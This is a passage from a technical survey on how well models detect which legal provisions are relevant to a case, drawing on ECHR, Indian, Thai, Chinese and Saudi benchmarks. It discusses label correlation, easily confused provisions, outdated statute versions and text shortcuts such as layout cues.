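Pawar and colleagues ran the same methods on the Indian criminal cases that Paul and colleagues collected, where the list has 100 sections of the Penal Code. AoS's micro-F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.49 and its macro-F1 from 0.76 to 0.36.

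Someone using the detector would see many more errors per case in India than in Strasbourg. In Strasbourg, AoS misses about one Article in every four cases and wrongly identifies one in about every two. An Indian case has 3.9 relevant sections on average. AoS would typically name four or five sections, about two of them correct, and miss about two relevant ones.

There are ten times as many Indian sections as Convention Articles, so a model has more chances to err. The Indian sections are also shorter, averaging 45 words against 138, which gives a model less to compare with the facts. Some are nearly identical. Sections with more training cases tended to have higher F1 scores (a correlation of 0.47), but that leaves most of the variation unexplained.

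GPT-4o mini reached a micro-F1 of 0.40 on a random sample of 1,000 of these cases, compared with 0.47 for AoS. In this test, GPT-4o mini could name only sections from a shortlist of five.

In August 2026, Adhikary and colleagues published results for a much shorter list of seven sections of Indian law. They fine-tuned several BERT-type models and prompted four larger ones with a description of each section: GPT-4, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama-3.1-70B and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. All four larger models were well behind the leading models by then. InLegalBERT, which was pretrained on Indian legal texts, did best overall.

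| Section | InLegalBERT, fine-tuned | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rioting | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Destroying evidence | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Murder | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Rape | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Cheating | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Cruelty to a wife | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Criminal intimidation | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Mean of the seven | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.73 |

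Each mean in the bottom row is the average of the seven scores above it. Adhikary and colleagues print slightly different macro-F1 figures for some models, such as 0.82 for InLegalBERT. The difference affects their conclusion that GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning ranks above every other prompted model. The printed figures put it ahead of DeepSeek with a few solved examples, 0.75 to 0.71, but the recalculated means put DeepSeek ahead, 0.75 to 0.73. Neither ranking is reliable, because the test set has only 30 to 63 cases per section.

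The prompt made more difference than the choice of model. GPT-4's mean score was 0.56 without examples and 0.73 with step-by-step reasoning, but only 0.21 when it had to explore and compare branching lines of reasoning. A prompted model's low score may therefore reflect the prompt more than the model's ability.

Criminal intimidation was the hardest section for nearly every model, and again a lack of examples can't be the main reason. InLegalBERT scored about twice as high on cruelty to a wife and on rape, though it had similar numbers of training cases for them (118 and 105, compared with 116 for criminal intimidation). The experts' labels may be at fault. In one case from the dataset, three men carrying axes and a plough fatally attacked a landowner who had told them not to cross his land, and threatened the relatives who came to help him. The experts labeled the case with only murder and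 rioting, so a prediction of criminal intimidation would count as a false positive, although the facts describe threats of violence. Threats are common in violent crime, and courts have less reason to rule on them when there is also a murder to consider.

### Naming norms without a list

Every detector described so far chose from a fixed list. That suits a reviewer who works with ten principles, but it makes the task easier, because the detector never has to produce a norm unprompted. Scores also leave out any missed norm that isn't on the list, such as Article 13 after LexGLUE dropped it.

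The issue-spotting questions in LegalBench reveal even more of the answer. According to *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025), LegalBench's issue-spotting category covers both specific unanswered legal questions and areas of law that the facts implicate. But in the forum-post task, the question itself names the area of law. GPT-4 did best of the 20 models that Guha and colleagues tested in 2023.

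In *Thomson*, a report on a model built by Thomson Reuters, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) ran ten newer large models on all of LegalBench, and the models scored between 76.8% and 84.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.8%, GPT-5.4 82.3% and the Chinese open model Kimi K3 83.3%. Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller open model, scored 83.1%. LegalBench evidently now does little to separate strong models. These totals also don't measure issue spotting on its own, since a model that was poor at it could make up the points on questions about contracts or definitions.

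Xie and colleagues set a harder task in September 2026. Models had to describe the 1,303 disputed issues in 430 Chinese cases in their own words, without a list to choose from. In a dispute over a freezer, for instance, the issues might include whether it was defective and whether the defect caused the buyer's losses. These issues are narrower than provisions of law, but finding them requires much the same skill.

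Each model was tested in three ways. In the plain version, the prompt contained only the task and the two sides' statements. In the guided version, the prompt also defined a disputed issue, explained the legal categories and described how to reason through a lawsuit. In the retrieval version, a search tool added five entries from a collection of 441 issues that commonly arise in 27 types of lawsuit. The scores are F1, computed for each case and then averaged.

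| Model | Plain | Guided | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| LegalOne-R1 (legal model) | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| DISC-LawLLM (legal model) | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Guidance lowered every model's score, though only slightly in some cases, and retrieval raised every score. GPT-5.2 gained the most from retrieval, at nine points, while Gemini-3-Flash gained about one. The retrieved entries came from the same type of lawsuit as the case, so the model got five likely candidates for a case that has three issues on average. This makes the task closer to choosing from a closed list. The two models with special legal training scored lowest in the plain version, behind general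 models of similar size.

Open answers are harder to score, because two people can describe the same issue in different words. Xie and colleagues used another model, Qwen-3.5-27B, as a judge. For each issue that a model described, the judge picked the most similar issue in the answer key and then decided whether the two were the same. On 230 expert-annotated issues, it made the second decision correctly 85% of the time. Its overall agreement with the experts had a kappa of 0.67, compared with 0.18 for a standard measure of word overlap.

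The judge's matching has an error rate of 15%, so small differences between models mean little. Gemini-3-Flash's gain from retrieval could easily be noise, though GPT-5.2's probably isn't. The method also penalises models for dividing up a dispute differently from the experts. If a model combines two of the experts' issues into one, the judge can match it to only one of them, and the other counts as a miss.

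Some of the misses may have been unavoidable. The experts could read the court's findings, reasoning and decision when they wrote the answer key, but the models received only the parties' claims and defences. GPT-4o had reconstructed these from the judge's summary, so they may lack details that the judge considered unimportant.

### The right section in the wrong version

Changes in the law are a further problem for a detector that can search it. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested models on questions drawn from Thai court decisions. Each model had to give a verdict, explain its reasoning and cite the sections that applied. The paper scored the overlap between the model's sections and the court's, and gave the whole answer a mark out of 10 based on the Thai bar examination's marking scheme.

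Their public ranking, from November 2026, has 33 models and 500 test questions. Each model answers from memory, then with the court's sections supplied, and then with a tool for searching Thai law. Only five of the open-weight models could recall any Thai law. The search tool improved the results of 27 of the 33 models and worsened those of the other six. With the tool, the best model scored 7.78 out of 10, and the best open-weight model 6.39. These scores are for whole answers, so 7.78 does not mean that the model found 78% of the relevant sections.

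In one question, an insured woman had died without a husband, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The court refused the claim in 2014 because the section listing the eligible heirs did not mention siblings. A 2015 amendment added them. Given the current text, a model answered that the sister should get the money. Given the older text, it gave the court's answer. Both answers relied on the same section, so a score that only compares section numbers would be the same for both.

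Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured how much such mistakes lowered the marks of 13 open-weight models. Reading the current text of an amended section lowered the mark by 0.25 points on average. Marks fell by 0.45 points where the rule itself had changed and did not fall where only the wording had. They fell by 0.79 points where the legislature had repealed the section.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that 51% of 156,650 Thai court decisions cite at least one provision that has since changed. Among Supreme Court decisions, the figure is 67%. They also checked 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions, including LexGLUE and the Strasbourg datasets. The answers in 44 of them cite statutes, at least in part, but none of the 53 tests whether a model used the right version of a statute.

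Changes in the law over time matter less for a detector than for a model that has to decide the case. If the detector correctly names the section on heirs, a reviewer can look up the text that was in force at the time of the events. But a detector that searches only current law can't find a section that has since been repealed, and it may list one that did not exist then.

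## Norms that occur together and norms that look alike

A high F1 score doesn't show why a detector assigned a norm to a case. If two norms often arise in the same cases, a detector can assign one simply because it has detected the other. It can also identify the right kind of situation but assign the wrong norm when two norms have nearly the same wording.

### Why norms occur together

Label correlation is the tendency of certain norms to be at issue in the same cases. Some of it comes from the law. Article 14 of the Convention bans discrimination only in the enjoyment of the Convention's other rights, so applicants plead it together with one of those rights. Pawar and colleagues quote a LexGLUE case about whether different-sex couples should have access to registered partnerships, in which the complaint combined Article 14 with Article 8, the right to private and family life.

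This link is much stronger in one direction than in the other. According to Santosh and colleagues, applicants alleged a breach of Article 14 in 4.9% of LexGLUE's training cases and of Article 8 in 11.7%. Even if every discrimination complaint had concerned private or family life, 58% of the Article 8 cases would have included no complaint under Article 14. A detector can therefore infer from discrimination that another right is at issue, but not the reverse. To detect discrimination, it has to find signs of unequal treatment in the facts, such as police officers' repeated references to a man's Roma origin while they ill-treated him. That may be one reason why Article 14 is hard to detect. The AoS model of Pawar and colleagues had an F1 of only 0.5 on it.

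Norms also occur together because of which cases reach a court. Santosh and colleagues point out that some complaints, such as those about prison overcrowding, arise mostly in particular states. If prisoners in those states also tend to complain about the length of their detention, Articles 3 and 5 will be correlated in the archive, even though nothing in the Convention links them.

The mix of cases can also make norms less likely to occur together. Applicants alleged a breach of Article 6 in 60% of the training cases, and almost every case in the archive involves some alleged breach. If every case had at least one of the ten Articles, the 40% without Article 6 would each have at least one other Article. Since cases average 1.46 Articles, those with Article 6 would then have at most 0.77 others on average. A detector could learn from this to name some other right whenever it sees no sign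 of an unfair trial. That would produce false positives on an AI assistant's transcripts, many of which may implicate no principle that needs checking.

### A good score without looking for the norm

Suppose that norm X is at issue in 400 of 1,000 cases, and norm Y in 300 of those 400 and in 50 others. One detector reports Y when, and only when, X is at issue. It has 300 hits, 100 false alarms and 50 misses, so its F1 for Y is 0.80. Another detector uses evidence of Y itself and makes some mistakes both in cases with X and in cases without it.

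| Cases | Number | Y named by copying X | Y named from its own evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 300 | 300 | 240 |
| X only | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Y only | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Neither | 550 | 0 | 50 |
| F1 for Y | | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The two scores are equal, but a reviewer who already knows whether X applies learns nothing more about Y from the copying detector. It doesn't identify which of the 400 X cases involve Y, and it misses all 50 cases in which Y arises alone.

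The copying detector's score also depends on the mix of cases staying the same. Suppose somebody runs both detectors on another 1,000 cases, in which Y arises in 100 of the 400 X cases and in 200 of the other 600. The copying detector's F1 drops to 0.29. If the other detector's error rates stay the same, its F1 drops only to 0.75.

It is reasonable to use correlation as evidence. In the original cases, knowing that X is at issue raises the probability of Y from 35% to 75%, and a lawyer with vague facts would take that into account. But a detector should be able to change its answer when the facts are clear.

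### Are norms independent given the facts?

Valvoda, Cotterell and Teufel (2022), in *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction*, built their models on the assumption that they are. For each Article $k$, $C_k$ records whether the applicant claimed a violation. $O_k$ records whether the court found a violation, rejected the claim or had no claim to decide. With $f$ for the facts and $K$ for the number of Articles, the assumption is:

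$$p(O, C \mid f) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(O_k, C_k \mid f)$$

This is compatible with any amount of correlation in the archive, as long as the facts explain all of it. If a model is given the facts that the police beat a man and held him without a court order, adding that he cited Article 3 should not change its estimate for Article 5.

Valvoda and colleagues argue that each Article protects a separate right, and that a breach of one doesn't entail a breach of another. Even libel and slander need separate consideration. This describes the law fairly, but it doesn't establish independence, because one breach can make another more likely without entailing it. Allegations also depend on lawyers' habits, and a lawyer who likes to plead every possible Article will add several to the same application. Article 14 is a clearer exception, since its text refers to the other rights. Valvoda and colleagues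 suggest relaxing the independence assumption in future work.

Asking a model a separate question about each norm doesn't prevent copying between norms, because the model bases every answer on the same facts. If it has learned that beatings usually come with unlawful detention, a passage about a beating will raise its estimate for Article 5, even if it doesn't use its answer for Article 3.

### Giving the model the allegations

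Violation prediction has a similar problem, because a court usually finds a violation once an applicant has alleged one. A model can score well by recognising the subject of a case and predicting that the applicant wins. Valvoda and colleagues measured how well models could predict which claims the court would reject. Their best simple models had an F1 of 75.1 for violations but 10.1 for rejected claims, below the 11.1 of random guessing. A model that first predicted the claims and then which of them would succeed reached 24.0 for rejected claims.

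Santosh and colleagues separated the two steps by giving the model the answer to the first. In their Task A|B, the model receives the facts and the list of alleged Articles and predicts which of them the court found violated. This is close to the judges' position, since they also know what the applicant has alleged.

They also introduced a stricter score, hard-macro-F1. For each Article, the negative examples are only those cases in which the applicant alleged a violation and the court didn't find one. This leaves out easy negatives, such as freedom of expression in a case about prison conditions. Their baseline model's scores in 2022 were:

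| Input | Macro-F1 | Hard-macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only (Task A) | 58.8 | 55.3 |
| Facts and allegations (Task A given B) | 68.2 | 59.0 |

The allegations raised macro-F1 by more than nine points but hard-macro-F1 by less than four. Most of the improvement therefore came from knowing which Articles to consider, and the model remained poor at telling successful complaints from unsuccessful ones. All four figures measure how well it predicted violations, not how well it found relevant norms.

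The hard scores must also use a different kind of F1 from the table's other column. Leaving out negative examples can only remove false alarms, so an ordinary F1 would stay the same or rise, but the hard scores are lower. They most likely average two F1 scores for each Article, one for violations and one for non-violations.

That would make the hard score much better at detecting a model that copies the allegations. At the violation rates in the training data, a model that called every allegation a violation would have an ordinary macro-F1 of about 80, higher than the trained model's 68.2. Its average over the two kinds of F1 would be about 40, because it would never identify a non-violation. The comparison with the trained model is loose, since the test cases are more recent and the court may have found violations at a different rate in them.

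### What modelling the dependence adds

Santosh, Perez San Blas and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Task Dependency and Contrastive Learning for Case Outcome Classification*, modelled the links between Articles instead of treating each Article independently. Their model summarises the facts separately for each Article, giving more weight to the sentences that matter for that Article. It then adjusts each summary using the others, on the grounds that applicants often allege violations of certain Articles together. The model predicts which Articles were alleged, then uses those predictions and the features behind them to predict violations. An extra term in the training objective groups cases that share an Article and, within each group, those with the same outcome.

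They compared this with a model that learned both tasks but had none of these additions.

| | Plain two-task model | Full model | Full model without the link from allegations to violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegations, macro-F1 | 69.2 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| Violations, macro-F1 | 58.1 | 65.2 | 59.1 |
| Violations, hard-macro-F1 | 55.6 | 60.9 | 57.1 |

The link from allegations to violations clearly helped the model predict violations. But it connects two facts about the same Article. Valvoda and colleagues never assumed those facts were independent, and their own best model for rejected claims uses the same link. The two papers disagree about whether one Article carries information about another. The 2023 experiments don't test this separately, because none of them removed only the links between Articles.

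The row on allegations matters most for relevance. All the additions together raised macro-F1 by less than two points, and an unknown part of that gain came from the connections between Articles. Even a large gain would not show whether the model had become better at reading the facts or had only learned which Articles tend to appear together.

### Norms that look alike

Two norms can also be hard to tell apart because they cover nearly the same conduct. Pawar and colleagues give an example from the Indian Penal Code. Section 465 punishes forgery in general, with up to two years in prison. Section 467 punishes the forgery of particular documents, such as a will, a valuable security or a receipt for money, and allows a life sentence. In one case, a man named Murkute accused a bank's president and secretary of inserting a false clause into the bank's minutes book. The answer key includes Section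 465 but not Section 467, because a minutes book isn't one of the listed documents.

Among the 100 Indian sections in the dataset, 67 pairs had texts with a similarity above 0.75, where 1 means that the model used for the comparison detects no difference in meaning. No two of the ten Convention Articles were that similar. AoS tended to do worse on sections that closely resembled several others, but it also did worse on sections with few training examples, so it is hard to say how much the similarity contributed.

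Naming Section 467 in Murkute's case may or may not be a mistake, depending on what the list of norms is for. The section doesn't apply, but it is relevant because a lawyer would have to check which documents it covers to rule it out. A detector that named only Section 467 would raise a false alarm and miss the section that applies, so a list with both sections is better for a reviewer.

Most research on confusable norms has aimed to choose one of them. *Distinguish Confusing Law Articles for Legal Judgment Prediction* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) deals with Chinese criminal law, where Article 385 covers bribes taken by state staff and Article 163 covers those taken by employees of companies and other organisations. The paper's model, LADAN, first groups articles with similar wording. It then removes the features each article shares with others in its group from its representation of that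 article. For a new case, it predicts the relevant group and gives more weight to the words that distinguish the articles in that group.

Simply deleting the shared words would not have worked. Suppose you delete from Article 385 the words it shares with Article 163, and from Article 389, on offering bribes to state staff, the words it shares with the article on bribing company employees. The remaining texts are almost the same, because both concern state staff and neither shows whether the bribe was taken or offered.

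In one example, a man who worked at a land bureau took 25,000 yuan for a blank registration form. In another, a company manager took 40,000 yuan from a contractor. LADAN's first pass focused on the payments and the abuse of position, which both cases share, and its second pass gave more weight to the men's jobs. On the smaller of two datasets, the parts of the model that handle similar articles raised macro-F1 from 75.0 to 76.5. This score is an average over 103 articles, so the gain on the easily confused ones could be larger. Xu, Wang and colleagues had also removed every case to which more than one article applied, so they did not test whether the model could recognise that two similar articles were both relevant.

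Later models still have this problem. *Distinguish Confusion in Legal Judgment Prediction via Revised Relation Knowledge* (2024) describes the main difficulty as finding features that are essential but rare. Liang (2026) argues in *LLM-Assisted Causal Structure Disambiguation and Factor Extraction for Legal Judgment Prediction* that mainstream methods still rely on statistical correlation between facts and judgments and don't explicitly model the elements of each offence.

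### How much similar wording hurts

Abu Shairah, AlHarbi and colleagues (2025) used *ALARB*, a benchmark built from 13,344 Saudi commercial cases, to test the effect of similar alternatives directly. They first tried to find the relevant articles by comparing the facts of each case with every article in eight statutes and their regulations. The results were so poor that they switched to multiple choice, where a model reads the facts and picks the applicable article from four options, one of which the court had cited.

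In the easier version, the three wrong options are random articles from the same statute as the right one. In the harder version, they are the three articles closest in meaning to the right one, from any of the statutes. Each version has 1,159 questions, and guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Random articles from the same statute | Most similar articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 76.8% |
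| o4-mini | 90.1% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86.7% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.6% | 67.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 82.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.2% | 71.3% |
| AceGPT-v2-8B | 81.8% | 52.7% |

GPT-4o made more than twice as many errors with similar alternatives as with random ones. Random alternatives also hid differences between models. AceGPT scored within a point of Qwen3-14B when the alternatives were random, but almost 19 points lower when they were similar. Stronger models are available now, but a benchmark with random alternatives would still overstate how well any model separates similar norms.

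Some of the extra errors may not be real, because the court cited about three articles per case on average, and an article very similar to a relevant one may be relevant too. The format also forces the model to choose a single article, which a detector wouldn't have to do.

In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) grouped easily confused Chinese criminal provisions into clusters and asked models to name only the articles in a cluster that applied, which could be several or none. In cases where at least one applied, GPT-5.2 named exactly the right articles 59% of the time. It left out a correct article in 39% of these cases and named a wrong one from the cluster in 6%, with a few cases containing both errors. Leaving out an article, the more common error, is also the more harmful one for a reviewer who works from the list.

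Prompting changed the results only slightly. GPT-5.2 left out a correct article in 35% of cases when the prompt included solved examples, and in 42% when it included instructions to reason through the elements of each offence.

Chen, Cai and colleagues also built LexGuard, a larger system based on GPT-5.2. It translates statutes into logical conditions, has one agent argue for the prosecution and another for the defence, and uses a program to check the extracted facts against each article's conditions. LexGuard was exactly right in 89% of cases and left out a correct article in 10%. But the percentages suggest that GPT-5.2 and LexGuard were scored on different sets of cases. LexGuard's errors were all in small clusters of three or four cases, and in three of those clusters it found none of the correct articles.

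### Testing for copying and confusion

To find out whether a detector copies, researchers can score norm Y only on cases that involve norm X. F1 is a poor measure for this. In the invented example, the detector that names Y in all 400 X cases has an F1 of 0.86 on them, higher than its overall score, although it doesn't distinguish between them. Two separate rates are more informative, how often the detector names Y when Y is relevant and how often it does when Y isn't. Both rates are 100% for the copying detector, while the one that looks for evidence of Y has rates of 80% and 20%. Researchers should report results for the 50 cases with Y alone separately. The copying detector names Y in none of these cases, and the other names it in 80%.

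This takes more data than most benchmarks have for rare norms. If Article 14, which prohibits discrimination, is as common in LexGLUE's 1,000 test cases as in the training cases, only about 50 test cases involve it, and those are split among all the rights that can accompany it.

Researchers can also hold out combinations of norms. They remove every case with both X and Y from the training data, keep the cases with only one of them, and test the detector on the cases they removed. Since Article 14 applies only together with another Article, they could instead hold out discrimination complaints about property and train on those about family life or free speech. If the detector then misses discrimination in the property cases, it has probably learned particular pairings. Because having fewer examples also lowers scores, the fair comparison is with a detector trained without the same number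 of randomly chosen discrimination cases. This test is easier than one on an Article that the detector never saw in training. Researchers can't run it on prompted models whose training data only the developer controls, but they can still give those models cases with unusual combinations.

The most direct test for look-alike norms is a minimal pair, two versions of a case that differ in one fact that matters. If the land bureau in the bribery case becomes a private surveying company, Article 163 should apply instead of Article 385. If the bank's officers forged a will instead of the minutes book, Section 467 should also apply. Researchers should count a pair as correct only if both answers are right. A detector that always named Article 385 would get half of the bribery cases right but none of the pairs. The two versions should also match in length, format and other clues, so that only the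 legal difference can explain a change in the answer.

Chen, Cai and colleagues made 8,000 pairs of short criminal cases along these lines. When an edit should have changed the applicable articles, GPT-5.2 gave exactly the right new set 69% of the time, and LexGuard 77%. Some of the pairs are not minimal. In one, the edit adds an intermediary, a benefit and a voluntary surrender to a bribery case, and the correct answer adds Article 67, which covers surrender. A model could get this right by responding only to the surrender and not to the other two changes.

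These pairs test whether a model can identify which articles apply. To test whether it can identify which are relevant, experts would have to label each version with the articles someone would need to consider. For example, if the man who took the bribe worked for a partly state-owned company, both bribery articles would be relevant, because someone would have to decide whether he counted as state staff.

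## Finding shortcuts in the text

A detector can also rely on shortcuts, which are features of the text that predict the label in the data but have no bearing on whether the norm applies. In October 2022, Santosh and colleagues found several in the Strasbourg cases, some caused by the way the court lays out its documents. The models they tested are obsolete, but anyone who collects labeled situations can still use their method.

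### How the layout gave away the answer

The clearest shortcuts were in the 2019 dataset, where a model reads the facts of a case and predicts whether the court found any violation. The training data had 3,551 violations and 3,549 non-violations, but 2,608 of the non-violations were inadmissible cases. Namazov and colleagues found the same labeling error in the test set.

When the court rules on the merits, it gives the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer in a procedure section before the facts. When it declares a case inadmissible, it usually gives them in a formulaic sentence at the start of the facts. The dataset contains only the facts, so almost all the inadmissible cases began with this sentence and the other cases lacked it. The paragraph numbers also differed, because facts that follow a procedure section start at a higher number.

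| Training cases | Violation | Non-violation |
|---|---|---|
| Average first paragraph number | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Average length in sentences | 55 | 35 |
| Share containing the word "represented" | 17% | 68% |

A model could therefore do well without using what happened to the applicant. A rule that predicted a violation whenever the word "represented" was missing would have been right in about three quarters of the training cases.

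Santosh and colleagues confirmed that trained models used these cues. When they inserted "represented" into the facts of a case where the court had found a violation, the prediction flipped, though they don't report how often this worked. When they removed the paragraph numbers from the test cases, the macro-F1 of a model trained on the original texts fell from 81.2 to 51.2, close to the score of about 50 expected from a coin toss.

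Some of that drop may have come from the unfamiliar format, since the model was trained only on numbered text. A model trained without the numbers scored 82.7, slightly higher than the original. It could still have relied on the formulaic sentence, so its score doesn't show that it had learned to judge the merits.

LexGLUE contains only admissible cases, so this giveaway doesn't affect its allegation data, but the same problem could easily recur elsewhere. For example, if somebody trains a detector on AI assistants' transcripts, and most examples of one principle come from a company's testing tool, the detector could learn to recognise the tool's opening lines instead of the situations where the principle is relevant.

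### Listing the cues and hiding them

A simple first check is to measure how accurate a rule can be without using the text. O'Sullivan and Beel (2019), in *Predicting the Outcome of Judicial Decisions*, trained a separate model for each of 12 Articles to predict whether the court had found a violation. Their models were right 68.8% of the time, which might have looked respectable without a baseline. Always guessing the most common past outcome for each Article was right 86.7% of the time. This comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because they were trained on equal numbers of violations and non-violations, while about 87% of the test judgments were violations.

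Santosh and colleagues used small decision trees to find the cues. Each tree classified a case by checking its words in up to three successive steps. They recorded the words a tree used, removed them from the data and trained another tree, which had to rely on other predictive words. The first trees could score nearly as well as BERT-type models, which suggested that single words were enough for much of the task.

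To keep out words that were predictive only by luck, they filtered the vocabulary by local mutual information. For a word $t$ and a label $y$:

$$\mathrm{LMI}(t,y) = p(t,y)\,\log\frac{p(t \mid y)}{p(t)}$$

The logarithm is large when a word is much more common in cases with the label than in general. Multiplying it by $p(t,y)$, which reflects how often the word and the label occur together, keeps the score low for a word that appears in only two or three cases.

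A specialist in Convention law then marked the irrelevant words on the list. She counted a word as relevant if a human rights lawyer could use it, taken on its own, in legal reasoning. For predicting any violation, the irrelevant words included "represented", "national", "practising" and "lawyer". For allegation prediction, they included "born", "adjourned", "noted", "hearing" and "detained". This took her far less time than marking up passages in thousands of cases would have.

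The last step was to train a model that could not easily use the irrelevant words, the length of the text or the identity of the state. The model has a feature extractor $F$, which turns a case $x$ into a list of numbers, and a classifier $C$, which uses those numbers to predict the label $y_c$. For each distracting attribute $k$, Santosh and colleagues added a discriminator $D_k$, which tries to work out the attribute's value $y_k$ from the same numbers. With $L$ for the size of a prediction error and $\theta$ for the adjustable parameters of each part, training pursues two goals at once:

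$$\min_{\theta_{d_k}} L\big(D_k(F(x)),\, y_k\big) \quad \text{for each } k$$

$$\min_{\theta_f,\,\theta_c} \Big[ L\big(C(F(x)),\, y_c\big) - \sum_k \lambda_k\, L\big(D_k(F(x)),\, y_k\big) \Big]$$

The first line trains each discriminator to predict its attribute. The second trains the extractor and classifier to predict the label, and the minus sign rewards the extractor when the discriminators predict badly. If a discriminator can still predict from the extractor's numbers that the case was against Russia, the extractor has to change until the discriminator can't. The weight $\lambda_k$ sets how much predictive accuracy to risk in order to hide the attribute.

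A gradient reversal layer lets all the parts train together. A neural network learns by passing a correction, the gradient, backwards from its errors through each part. The layer sits between the extractor and a discriminator and passes data forwards unchanged. On the way back, it multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$, so the correction that improves the discriminator also pushes the extractor to make the discriminator's task harder.

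This treatment can hide only attributes that somebody has thought to list, and it may hide them incompletely. Before the treatment, the words at the start of sentences had an unusually strong influence on predictions, perhaps because the model was in effect counting sentences. Their influence was weaker afterwards, but some remained.

### Results for allegation prediction

Allegation prediction (Task B) is the only task in Santosh and colleagues' study that tests relevance. To check whether the treated model relied on better parts of the text, they compared the paragraphs that most influenced its predictions with those a legal expert had marked as supporting the allegations in 50 test cases. If the expert had marked ten paragraphs in a case, for example, they took the ten most influential paragraphs and counted how many he had also marked.

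| Model | Overlap with expert (%) | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of paragraphs | 36.7 | | |
| Original model | 39.1 | 78.1 | 68.4 |
| Paragraph numbers removed | 41.5 | 77.8 | 66.9 |
| Numbers removed, state hidden | 42.4 | 76.3 | 66.6 |
| Numbers removed, length hidden | 43.6 | 78.1 | 67.2 |
| Numbers removed, words hidden | 43.3 | 77.7 | 66.4 |
| Numbers removed, all three hidden | 44.8 | 77.5 | 66.8 |

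The original model's overlap with the expert was barely better than chance, although its micro-F1 was 78.1. The full treatment raised the overlap by almost six points and lowered micro-F1 by less than one point. With only 50 cases, each overlap figure has a standard error of about three points, so the ranking of the individual measures is unreliable. However, the full treatment did better than removing paragraph numbers alone, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03). More than half of the most influential paragraphs were still ones the expert had not marked.

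In the tasks about violations, the overlap also rose, from 29.7 to 34.5 for predicting whether the court found any violation, where chance was 28.2, and from 40.1 to 46.0 for predicting which Articles it found violated. When the model also received the allegations, the overlap rose from 41.4 to 44.9. For that last task, the Convention specialist also rated the highlighted words in 40 cases on a scale from −2 to 2. Her rating for highlighting enough of the text was 0.15 with only the paragraph numbers removed and 0.55 with the full treatment. Her rating for avoiding irrelevant words rose from 0.48 to 0.63.

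The word lists worked less well for allegation prediction than for the older task. The trees' accuracy fell steeply in the older task after about five rounds of removing words, but it hardly fell in allegation prediction. No single word revealed the answer there, and the topic of the case was visible almost everywhere in the text, so there were always more words about police misconduct or court proceedings to replace the ones removed.

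### When a topic word is good evidence

A detector of relevant norms may be right to use the topic of a case. The specialist marked "detained" as irrelevant for allegation prediction, and the word alone doesn't show that a detention was unlawful. But a man's detention is an excellent reason to consider Article 5, which is enough to make the article relevant. The model that overlooked K.I.'s detention needed to give such words more weight.

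The specialist also rejected the word "religious" when the task was to predict violations from the facts and the allegations. She reasoned that restrictions connected with religion can fall under several Articles, and that the court decides freedom-of-religion cases by criteria such as tolerance and pluralism. Those are good reasons not to predict a violation from the word, but much weaker reasons to ignore it when deciding whether to consider Article 9, which protects freedom of religion.

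Hiding a topic word can also remove related information about the case. To stop a discriminator from predicting whether "detained" occurs in a case, the extractor would have to suppress everything that makes the word likely, including arrest warrants, cells and bail hearings. The scores for allegation prediction barely fell, so the extractor probably kept most of this information. Suppressing more of it could produce a detector that no longer relies on the words the expert ruled out but also fails to identify unlawful detention.

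Topic words can still mislead. If customs officers detained a lorry, the word "detained" suggests Article 5, but the case is probably about property. A detector that only recognises topics will also tend to miss norms with no vocabulary of their own, such as the ban on discrimination, which can arise in a case about schools, pensions or policing.

A reasonable test for telling a relevant cue from a shortcut is whether someone who knew only that cue would have a reason to check the norm. "Detained" passes when it refers to a person, and "represented" fails. Many cues fall in between. For example, Chalkidis and colleagues noticed in 2021 that their models treated mentions of health problems and medical examinations as support for Article 3 even when the case contained no concrete evidence of ill-treatment.

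A model could learn to associate health cues with Article 3 because people who say that the police beat them often have a doctor record their injuries, and prisoners complain about poor medical care. A reviewer should want Article 3 on her list when a detainee sees a doctor the morning after an interrogation, but not when a civil servant has a medical examination for a disability pension. If the detector responds in the same way to both, it is using the health cue as a shortcut.

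Chalkidis and colleagues found a similar problem with appeals to higher courts, which their models treated as support for Article 5. Appeals are a poor cue for any particular Article, since almost everyone who applies to Strasbourg must first go through the national courts. These findings come from a manual comparison with the expert's markup, and the paper doesn't count how often either cue led to a wrong Article. The team saw no sign of demographic bias in the passages the models selected, but noted that the models' internal representations might still be biased.

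Some of the words that most influence a model's answer are unrelated to the topic of the case. In *Rethinking the Development of Large Language Models from the Causal Perspective*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) masked one word at a time in European Court of Human Rights cases and measured how much this lowered Legal-BERT's score for the correct answer. The most influential 5% of words were mainly punctuation and function words such as "the" and "of". With only those words as input, the model kept 92% of its original performance.

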